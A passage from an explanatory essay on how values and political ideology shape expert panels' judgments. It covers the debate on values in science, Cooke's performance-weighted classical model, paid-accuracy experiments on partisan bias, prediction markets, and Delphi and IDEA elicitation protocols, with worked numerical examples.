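The method may have exaggerated the importance of criteria, because it invited participants to invent their own and did little to make them agree on a common list. Twelve participants are also too few to represent their professions. The study grouped them by institution and did not measure their political ideology, so it cannot show whether their choice of criteria was related to left–right ideology. Because the calculation lets a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another, participants who considered genetic modification wrong regardless of its benefits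 could express that view only by excluding GM crops altogether.

Researchers have since used the method on many other subjects. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* lists studies of geoengineering and of nanotechnology regulation in Denmark, along with a manual updated in 2025. The STEPS Centre describes the method's purpose as helping to "open up" technical assessment, which differs from producing a single recommendation.

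### Do scientists have to make value judgments?

Both designs assume that people can state the facts separately from their values. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot do science without making value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For instance, Rudner thought people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

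This argument applies directly to a panel that must call a chemical "safe" or "unsafe". Let *p* be the probability that the chemical is harmful, and suppose that missing a real danger would be *M* times as bad as imposing a needless ban. A ban is then the better choice when:

*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *M*)

If *M* is 99, the panel should ban the chemical when the probability of harm exceeds 1%. If *M* is 4, the threshold is 20%. A panel that puts the probability at 5% should therefore ban the chemical if *M* is 99 and allow it if *M* is 4.

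Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. One advantage is that the same finding can serve several purposes. If manufacturers want to use a chemical in both babies' bottles and ship paint, a single verdict of "safe" will not suit both, but regulators of either product can use an estimated 5% probability of harm.

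Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a toxicologist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must have judged the evidence for that figure to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something differs from accepting a hypothesis about it. In practice, the toxicologist still has to decide when to stop collecting data and write down a number.

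Reporting a range reduces the problem. If the toxicologist gives a probability of 2% to 12%, regulators with thresholds of 1% and 20% can both decide, because their decisions would be the same anywhere in that range. Only a regulator whose threshold falls inside the range, such as one at 10%, needs a more exact estimate. Rudner's point still holds, but it affects only this third regulator's decision.

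The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that values also affect choices scientists make before they calculate a probability. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers in different years disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumour risks exaggerating the danger, but a real danger may be missed if it is left out.

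Suppose 10 of 50 exposed rats have clear tumours and another 10 have doubtful ones. Among 50 unexposed rats, 5 have clear tumours and 1 has a doubtful tumour. If the pathologist counts only the clear tumours, the rates are 20% and 10%, so exposure adds 10 percentage points. If the pathologist also counts the doubtful ones, the rates are 40% and 12%, so exposure adds 28 points. A panel member could take either figure from the published study without realising that it depended on a judgment about whether it was worse to miss a real tumour or to count a false one.

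Someone who agrees with Jeffrey could ask the pathologist for probabilities here too. If each doubtful slide has a 50% chance of showing a tumour, the expected rates are 30% and 11%, a difference of 19 points. This works well for one choice, but a risk assessment involves many. Ten yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 possible analyses, and the teams that studied immigration and welfare used 58 combinations of just five choices.

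Probabilities help even less when scientists disagree about what to compare. *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*, a repost of an *EMBO Reports* article, describes large British field trials of crops engineered to survive weedkillers. Results published in 2003 showed that GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than conventional varieties, while GM maize was better. Some scientists objected that the trials should have compared the GM crops with conventionally bred plants that also tolerated weedkillers. The original comparison measures the effect of changing how farmers control weeds, while the proposed one isolates the effect of genetic modification. Both are factual, but choosing between them depends on what the public or the regulator wants to know, though an organiser with enough money could commission both.

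As Douglas explains, by 1980 the ideal of value-free science excluded only values unrelated to the pursuit of knowledge, so a scientist could still prefer a theory for its accuracy or simplicity. Supporters also accepted that ethics should influence which projects scientists pursue and how they treat human subjects. The dispute is over whether such values should also influence how scientists classify data and decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

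Douglas, in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, concludes that experts have a responsibility to consider the consequences of error when they make factual claims. Douglas (2023), in *The importance of values for science*, still counts judging whether evidence is sufficient among the proper uses of values. In Douglas's view, values may play an indirect role by influencing how much evidence a person requires. They may not play a direct role at this stage by serving as evidence themselves, so experts may not believe a claim because it suits their politics. For example, a toxicologist may demand strong proof that a product is safe because children will use it, but may not call it dangerous because they dislike the manufacturer.

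The distinction is easier to state than to enforce, because both toxicologists might write the same sentence in a panel's report, and the second could sincerely describe their reasoning in the same terms as the first. Elliott (2011) thinks that at least some versions of the distinction could serve as an ideal for scientists, but that philosophers still need to clarify it.

Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) argue in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* that organisers need to remove only blatant value statements. Values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect a decision, can remain. By this standard, a panel can count deaths as a harm because everyone involved thinks deaths are bad. It should not ask for the probability of "systemic oppression", as the Delphi study of AI risk did, without first agreeing on a definition. The standard is less useful for the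 rat slides, where a choice that looks technical could nearly triple the estimated risk.

### When values affect the facts people believe

Politics may influence the answer to even a perfectly worded factual question. Kahan and Braman argue in *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* that cultural cognition affects scientists' factual beliefs as well as the public's. If so, experts' answers to purely factual questions might look more objective than they are.

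Most of their evidence comes from the public, including a survey of 1,800 Americans. For specialists, they cite the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that worldview helped to explain whether toxicologists thought animal studies could reliably show that a chemical causes cancer, which is a factual question in the toxicologists' own field. They also cite an experiment in which scientists rated a study's methods as worse when it found evidence of extrasensory perception than when it found none. This experiment is weak evidence of political influence, because the scientists' priors about extrasensory perception could explain the result.

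The objection may be weaker for experts working within their training, as the judges and lawyers in Kahan's later experiment were, but panels on emerging technologies often have to address questions their members' training doesn't cover.

Kahan and Braman recommend designing policies that people with opposing worldviews can see as consistent with their values. They suggest that Americans with hierarchical or individualist worldviews found it easier to accept that air pollution was a problem once the proposed remedy was a market in emissions permits. They call their account of how people respond to scientific evidence in such disputes conjectural, but it suggests another explanation for the agreement in Denver. The chosen bullet had the extra stopping power the police wanted and caused less injury, as their critics wanted, so both sides may have trusted the ratings partly because they liked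 the result.

### What a panel organiser can do

An organiser does not have to settle the philosophical dispute to make a panel's value judgments easier to see. The simplest step is to ask separately what members think is likely and what standard they would apply. Suppose four members assess whether a gene-edited crop will become a serious weed within twenty years:

| Member | Estimated probability | Highest acceptable probability | Verdict |
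|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | Approve |
| B | 5% | 1% | Reject |
| C | 15% | 10% | Reject |
| D | 15% | 20% | Approve |

A vote would be tied, with B and C on the same side, even though B agrees with A about the crop and differs from A only in accepting less risk. A field trial that lowered C's estimate to 8% would change C's verdict, while B would need far stronger evidence. If the government set the acceptable probability at 10%, A's and B's estimates would support approval and C's and D's would support rejection, so the remaining disagreement would be entirely about the crop.

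Barke and colleagues surveyed radiation scientists to test whether experts can answer factual and value questions separately, and many gave different answers to each. The Denver case showed that a government can act on separate answers. Neither project randomly assigned some experts to separate questions and others to a question that combined them, so only argument supports the claim that separation produces less biased estimates.

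A second step is to have members record their values. The most useful values to record are those specific to the decision, such as how many needless bans a member would accept to prevent one disaster, or which harms they think the panel should count. Members should record these before they see the evidence, because someone who wants a particular verdict could otherwise choose a standard that produces it. An organiser can also ask about political ideology in confidence and publish only the overall pattern, although on a panel of twelve, readers might work out individual members' views even from a summary.

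Surveys of radiation and AI scientists show that many experts will answer questions about their values, and multicriteria mapping shows that such answers can help locate a disagreement. None of this research tested whether recording experts' values makes their estimates more accurate. Publishing panel members' values under their names could also backfire. In Kahan's fictitious-expert experiment, people judged a scientist's expertise partly by whether his conclusion suited their worldview. Readers who know a panel member's politics may find it even easier to dismiss an unwelcome estimate.

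A panel can report results by outlook without naming individual experts. RAND's *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* accompanies an online tool that shows what effects experts with different perspectives expect various American gun laws to have. Readers can then check whether a conclusion depends on which group of experts they trust.

The third step is to publish minority views. The Norwegian committee on gene technology did this point by point, so readers could distinguish its disputes over risk from its disputes over labelling and consultation. Minority statements are most informative when members explain whether they reject the majority's probability estimate, its standard of safety or its choice of what to assess. Some philosophers would go further and have scientists explain the values behind their methods in enough detail for readers to work out whether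 different values would have changed the result. For the rat study, that would mean publishing the tumour counts with and without the doubtful slides.

Stirling and Mayer point out that members of scientific advisory committees usually emphasise their common ground, even when they differ radically over which issues to include. Publishing a minority report would expose those differences. But the Norwegian case suggests a drawback, because members had less reason to look for a shared position once the committee had divided into two groups. An organiser could reduce this risk by collecting each member's estimates and standards privately before discussion begins, and drafting the majority and minority statements only at the end.

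## Scored forecasts and anonymous discussion rounds

Experts' politics can influence their answers even when the questions are purely factual. Organisers can try to reduce that influence by giving more weight or more money to people whose answers turn out to be right. They can also control what experts learn about one another before they settle on an estimate. Specialist panels have used both approaches, but most experiments measuring political bias recruited members of the public. The best evidence on professionals comes from economists, who made their forecasts individually.

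### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, experts answer the questions the panel wants to settle and a set of test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For each quantity, an expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Suppose the question is how many leaks a pipeline network had last year. An expert who answers 10, 30 and 80 sees a 5% chance of fewer than 10 leaks, an even chance of fewer than 30 and a 5% chance of more than 80.

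These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected if the probabilities are right | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 5th to 50th percentile | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 50th to 95th percentile | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

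Expert B's estimates were usually too high, since seven of the ten true values fell below B's 50th percentile. To score calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens, the organiser first measures how far each expert's results depart from the expected ones:

mismatch = 2 × *N* × the sum over the intervals of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

*N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and *p* is the share that should have fallen there. An interval that contains no true values adds nothing to the mismatch. For expert A, the mismatch is 20 × (0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45)), or 2.1. For expert B, it is 12.3.

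The calibration score is the probability that someone whose percentiles were right would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) describes it as the p-value of a likelihood-ratio test. Under the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, A scores about 0.55 and B about 0.006.

Experts could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges. The model therefore also scores informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrower, and multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. If A and B are equally informative, A gets 99% of the weight. Even if B were twice as informative, B would get only about 2%.

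Suppose the panel's real question is whether a new reactor's emissions will exceed a legal limit. A's percentiles imply a 2% chance and B's imply 20%. A simple average would give 11%, but the weighted average is 2.2%. The organiser has almost eliminated B's influence without needing to know whether B's errors came from politics, ignorance or carelessness.

### Political errors that the test can miss

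Performance weights can reduce ideological error only if the calibration questions reveal it. An expert who distrusts the nuclear industry might overestimate the number of past reactor faults, and so score lower, but still do very well on questions about the melting points of metals. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that calibration questions should come from the experts' own field and have observed true values. To detect ideological error, the questions also need to involve institutions or hazards that people with different politics judge differently.

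Even expert A's good score does not rule out a political pattern. Suppose five of the test questions were about accidents at private companies and five about accidents at public agencies. If A overestimated every company figure and underestimated every agency figure, but never by enough to miss the outer percentiles, the true values would still fall 0, 5, 5 and 0. A's score would be 0.55 although every error favoured public agencies. An organiser could detect this by sorting the errors by which political side they favour, which the standard score does not involve.

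The weights also cannot correct an error that everyone shares. They always add up to 100%, so if every expert overestimates a danger, the model can only give the most weight to whoever overestimates it least.

*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) applied the classical model to a politically charged subject. The study's facilitator wrote test questions about past changes in food prices. These are good tests of whether someone understands food markets. But an expert who opposed Brexit could have answered them well and still exaggerated the price rises it would cause, because estimating past prices doesn't require an opinion on Brexit.

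Related test questions cause a different problem. If all ten concern prices in the same year, one unexpected drought could push every true value above an expert's 95th percentile. According to the 2026 paper on dependent questions, a perfectly calibrated expert could get a very low score for being wrong about only one thing. An organiser might then mistake bad luck for bias. Asking about many unrelated events helps, though each extra question takes the experts' time.

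For risks that extend over a century, the main difficulty is finding comparable questions with known answers. An organiser can test a geoengineering specialist on how much past eruptions cooled the planet, but not on whether governments can jointly manage an artificial cooling scheme for eighty years. Organisers could weight experts by their short-term forecasts instead, but in the 2022 existential risk tournament, accuracy on those forecasts had no clear link to estimates of long-term risk.

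### How well performance weighting works

The classical model has been tested more than most ways of combining expert opinion. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 professional studies since 2006, in which 516 experts made 6,508 assessments of test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 of these studies and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one.

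That comparison used the same questions to choose the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to earlier comparisons by Cooke and a colleague, and adds that the two researchers measured success with the model's own formula, the product of calibration and informativeness. A fairer test is cross-validation, in which researchers set the weights using some of the questions and judge them on the rest. Ideally they would judge the weights on the panel's real questions, but the answers to those seldom become known.

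Critics also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, people expect to do best by stating their true beliefs. The Brier score, the square of the difference between a forecast and what happened, is proper. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening should expect a Brier score of 0.21 for answering 70% and a worse score of 0.25 for answering 90%. An expert who exaggerates for political effect should therefore expect a worse score. The classical model's score gives a weaker guarantee of honesty, although experts would need to understand it well to exploit it.

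All these comparisons measure overall accuracy. They cannot show how much of the improvement, if any, came from removing political error.

### Paying for correct answers

Survey answers may exaggerate political disagreement because some respondents support their party by giving answers they don't believe. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* describes this as cheerleading. A Republican who suspects that unemployment fell under a Democratic president might still tell a pollster that it rose, since there is no penalty for a wrong answer.

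Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested this in two experiments (*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, 2015). They asked all participants factual questions and offered some of them money for correct answers. The payments reduced the average difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other, according to an earlier version of the paper quoted in Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013).

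Bullock and colleagues also paid people for admitting that they didn't know, and many did so. Some of the apparent disagreement had therefore come from people who had no firm belief and guessed in their party's favour. Members of expert panels may feel pressure to answer questions outside their field, and letting them decline without embarrassment could remove guesses that depend mainly on their politics.

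Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, surveyed nationally representative samples of Americans about economic conditions. They randomly assigned some respondents to be offered money for accuracy and others to see an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. Both significantly reduced partisan differences in the answers. The appeal is more practical for many panels because it costs nothing and does not require the organiser to know the answers.

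Payment may have narrowed the gap without changing anyone's beliefs. People may have stopped giving answers just to support their party, or given the answer they thought the researchers would mark as correct. The remaining gap could be sincere disagreement, or the payments may have been too small to outweigh the pleasure of supporting one's party.

A 2024 experiment, *Do you really believe that?*, found even smaller differences when participants were paid for accuracy. About 15% of Republicans strongly rejected the claim that temperatures had risen over the past century, and about 30% of Democrats strongly rejected any link between an area's racial composition and its crime rate. But when people gave paid estimates on the same subjects, these extreme groups disappeared and the parties' typical answers were nearly the same. Payment may not explain all of the change, because a numerical estimate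 also gives people less opportunity to make a political statement than a question about whether they agree with a claim.

None of these participants were specialists answering questions in their own field. Experts may cheerlead less because colleagues can check their work, but those who have publicly campaigned for or against a technology may cheerlead more.

### Economists' growth forecasts

Professional forecasters have reasons to be accurate, but their politics still affect some of their predictions. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) uses 1986–2023 data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, most of whom work at banks, consulting firms and universities. The newspaper publishes each forecaster's name, so a bad prediction can damage a reputation. The researchers used the names to look up political donations, voter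 registrations and past work for partisan groups. They identified the political affiliations of 122 of the more than 300 economists in the sample (Lakdawala, 2025).

When a Republican was president, Republican economists predicted 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more growth than Democratic economists did. That gap is roughly 10–15% of average growth, according to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025). Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made similar growth predictions. Their forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates did not differ by party.

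Kay and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how noisy the data are. In their model, a forecast combines a prior with current information, and the prior counts for more when the information is unreliable. Suppose a Republican's prior for growth is 3.5%, a Democrat's is 2.5%, and both see data pointing to 2%. If growth data are so noisy that each gives the prior 35% of the weight, they will predict 2.5% and 2.2%. For a quantity that economists measure well, the prior might get only 5% of the weight, and the same difference in priors would leave the forecasts 0.05 percentage points apart.

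The priors seem to concern tax policy. Republican economists became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate, which suggests they sincerely expected such cuts to increase growth. If so, paying them for accuracy would not help much, because they already believed their forecasts were accurate.

Republican economists' forecasts were also less accurate under Republican presidents. Kay and colleagues take this as a sign that partisan optimism made them worse forecasters. But all four American recessions between 1986 and 2023 began under Republican presidents, so anyone more optimistic in those years would have looked worse, whatever the reason for their optimism. The 122 economists may also be more partisan than their colleagues, since the researchers could identify only those who had left a political record.

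This is the closest available evidence to a test of ideological priors among experts whose forecasts the public can check. It suggests that public scoring does not eliminate such priors when data are poor, as they usually are for emerging technologies. The effect was modest. An error of a third of a percentage point in a growth forecast matters to a finance ministry, but it is tiny compared with experts' disagreements about AI catastrophe.

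### Election markets and forecasting tournaments

Prediction markets reward accuracy more directly by letting people bet on events. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analysed trades on the 2024 American elections at Kalshi, a regulated exchange that supplied them with data. Traders were 86% male and half were under 30, so they were not representative of voters. Crane and Strumpf did not know each trader's politics, so they used the vote in the trader's home postcode as a proxy.

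People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, consistent with the mostly Democratic areas traders came from. Among people who made more than 100 trades, local politics was unrelated to which candidate they backed. These active traders accounted for 93% of the money, so they largely set the prices. Crane and Strumpf conclude that financial incentives can keep a market's prices unbiased even when its traders are unrepresentative.

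However, local voting is a poor guide to an individual's politics, especially for young men who bet on elections. A Trump supporter in a Democratic city would count as mostly Democratic. Politics mattered much more among 2016 traders on the PredictIt exchange, for whom Crane and Strumpf had party registrations. Registered Republicans put 58% of their presidential shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. Crane and Strumpf attribute the stronger effect to PredictIt's limit of $850 per contract, which kept profit-seeking traders from dominating. Better information about traders' politics may also explain some of it.

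The accuracy results are also less decisive than they look. In the presidential race, the markets without a low betting limit had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185, better than the 0.241 to 0.252 of the leading poll-based models. Trump won, so a forecaster who gave him a 58% chance throughout would have scored 0.18, and one who gave him a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. A few percentage points of extra confidence in the winner could therefore account for the whole difference. In 24 races for the House of Representatives, where Kalshi had little trading, a poll-based model did better than the market.

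Active traders may have been less partisan to begin with, so the results don't show that betting made anyone less biased. A panel cannot easily copy the market's method, since a small group of specialists lacks the high-volume traders who correct prices. The incentive also almost disappears for distant disasters, because few people would tie up money until 2100 and nobody could collect a winning bet on human extinction.

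Forecasting tournaments use rankings or prizes in place of bets. Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes (2019), in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, suggest that these tournaments could also moderate political attitudes. A participant who might otherwise declare a president's tariffs a triumph or a disaster has to give probabilities for specific results and then see what happens. In theory, people who do this repeatedly become more willing to revise their beliefs, and opposing camps move closer together.

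Specialists on a risk panel would need questions that resolve soon and bear on their dispute, and participants in the eight-week AI debate struggled to find such questions. More moderate attitudes would also not necessarily be more accurate. In *Predicting progress*, a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels, political ideology was of limited use in predicting accuracy. Choosing panel members for their political moderation is therefore unlikely to be a good substitute for checking their forecasts.

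### Delphi and IDEA, step by step

When nobody can score the answers soon enough, an organiser can still control how panel members influence one another. In an ordinary meeting, a famous or talkative member may speak first, and others may adjust their estimates out of deference. Delphi studies try to prevent this by replacing the meeting with rounds of anonymous answers:

1. Each member privately answers the same questions, often with reasons.
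2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers without names.
3. Members privately revise their answers or leave them unchanged.
4. The organiser repeats these steps if necessary, then pools the final answers.

The Delphi study of AI risks followed this general pattern. The IDEA protocol, a newer variation, adds a discussion between two private rounds. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

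1. Members study the question and privately give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate.
2. The organiser shows them the group's estimates without names, and they discuss their evidence and what the question means.
3. Members privately make a second estimate.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, so members never have to agree on a joint answer.

The discussion is useful when members have interpreted a question differently. Suppose four experts put the chance of a serious leak from a new kind of chemical plant at 2%, 3%, 10% and 40%. The fourth learns that the others excluded leaks that stay inside the building, and lowers the estimate to 12%. The average falls from about 14% to 7%. If the fourth expert's estimate had instead been high because of distrust of the plant's owner, the discussion would have revealed a disagreement that the organiser should report.

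IDEA protects minority views by not asking members to reach consensus. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to identify emerging issues in biological engineering, and kept scores anonymous in both rounds to reduce peer pressure. It cites evidence that sharing information improves the accuracy of Delphi-style forecasts, and that IDEA performed well relative to prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using IDEA accurately predicted which research findings other scientists could replicate.

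Some of this favourable evidence comes from the protocol's developers. Predicting whether a psychology experiment will replicate is also easier to check than predicting whether a microbe will escape from a factory. Still, the usual alternative has little supporting evidence. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, write that natural resource managers often rely on informal and largely untested ways of consulting experts.

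Anonymous feedback can make a group more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose the true value is 5 and three members answer 6, 12 and 18, for an average of 12. If everyone moves halfway to the average, their answers become 9, 12 and 15. They agree more closely, but the average is still 12. The average improves only if the more accurate members move less than the others. If the first member moves a tenth of the way and the third moves halfway, the average falls to 11.2. If those two swap, it rises to 12.8. On a political subject, the effect of feedback on accuracy may therefore depend on whether the members who move least are the best informed or the most partisan.

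### Exchanging estimates across party lines

Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, tested anonymous exchange on a question known to draw politically biased answers. They recruited 2,400 people, half liberal and half conservative, through Amazon's online labour market. Participants looked at a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and forecast how much there would be in 2025. The long-term trend was downward, but the last point had risen, so someone who wanted to see a recovery could read one into the graph. The researchers paid participants up to $2.50 for accuracy.

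Participants answered three times. Some worked alone, while others were in networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives and saw the average answer of four other members before revising their own. At first, about 61% of conservatives and 74% of liberals correctly forecast a decline. In *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?*, Sloane reports that after two rounds of anonymous exchange in mixed networks, 88% of conservatives and 86% of liberals did. Among people who worked alone, the share rose by 3 points for conservatives and 5 for liberals.

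In other mixed networks, participants saw either the Democratic and Republican logos at the bottom of the screen or the political ideology of the people whose answers they received. Centola told Sloane that the improvements "vanished completely" with the logos. That is true of whether people got the direction of the trend right, but the results differ for the size of their errors. The table shows how far the average error fell between the first and last answers, in millions of square kilometres of ice. An asterisk marks a reduction that the researchers found significantly larger than the one among people working alone.

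| Condition | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Mixed network, no political cues | 0.57* | 0.26* |
| Mixed network, party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Mixed network, members' ideology shown | 0.57 | 0.58* |

Conservatives' errors fell by almost exactly the same amount with and without political cues, although only one of the three results was statistically significant. Liberals improved most when they could see other people's ideology, but one unusual group lowered their average in the networks without cues. Political cues may well interfere with learning, but the evidence is too weak to support the claim that a logo destroys it.

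The experiment also used a single question, and the researchers could not identify any lasting effect on participants' beliefs about climate change. Specialists probably do not share the bias that the experiment corrected, because climate scientists would know why one year's rise in sea ice is weak evidence about the trend.

An experiment by Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) gives organisers another reason to hide political affiliations. *Epistemic spillovers* reports that people thought those who shared their politics were better at a non-political task, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. If specialists behave similarly, a toxicologist who knows that a colleague supports a rival party might undervalue that colleague's reading of a chemical test.

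The form in which members share their judgments may also matter. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, participants judged whether news stories were true and saw their peers' answers before revising their own. People of every political orientation were more likely to improve when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged yes-or-no answers. Probabilities of 55% and 95% both become "yes" in a vote, so members can't see which of their peers are unsure. An organiser who wants members to learn from feedback should therefore show them the group's probabilities as well as its verdicts.

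### Groups from a single party

Panels can't always recruit equal numbers from each political side, because most of the experts in a field may have similar politics. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) tested whether exchanging estimates would make politically similar groups more biased. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,120 Republicans and Democrats in the experiment answered factual questions on subjects such as unemployment and immigration. They were put in single-party groups of 35 and revised their answers twice, each time after seeing the average answer of four other members.

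The university release *Echo chambers may not be as dangerous as you think* (2019) reports that individual answers became 35% more accurate. The parties' answers also moved closer together, although neither group saw the other's. As in the example with three estimates, this happened because people who started closer to the truth tended to revise less, which pulled their group's average toward it.

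In the sea-ice project, 71% of conservatives forecast the correct trend after exchanging estimates only with one another, compared with 88% of those in politically mixed networks. Liberals did about equally well in both kinds of network. The researchers ran only five all-conservative networks, so they call this evidence preliminary.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) later reanalysed four other datasets in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that the benefit of exchanging estimates depends on how far a few members dominate the network and on how the first answers are distributed, which helps explain why such experiments can disagree. Everyone in the partisan experiments had the same number of contacts. Influence is much less equal in a committee with a powerful chair, and a chair who is wrong may shift everyone's estimates in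 the wrong direction.

Becker also cautions that participants had a reason to be accurate, and that groups trying to stir up controversy might behave differently. Experts who represent a company or a campaign may have a motive to stir up controversy. Anonymity is also harder to maintain among experts, because members of a small field often recognise one another's arguments. A facilitator can make recognition less likely by rewriting members' reasons in neutral language before sending them to the group.
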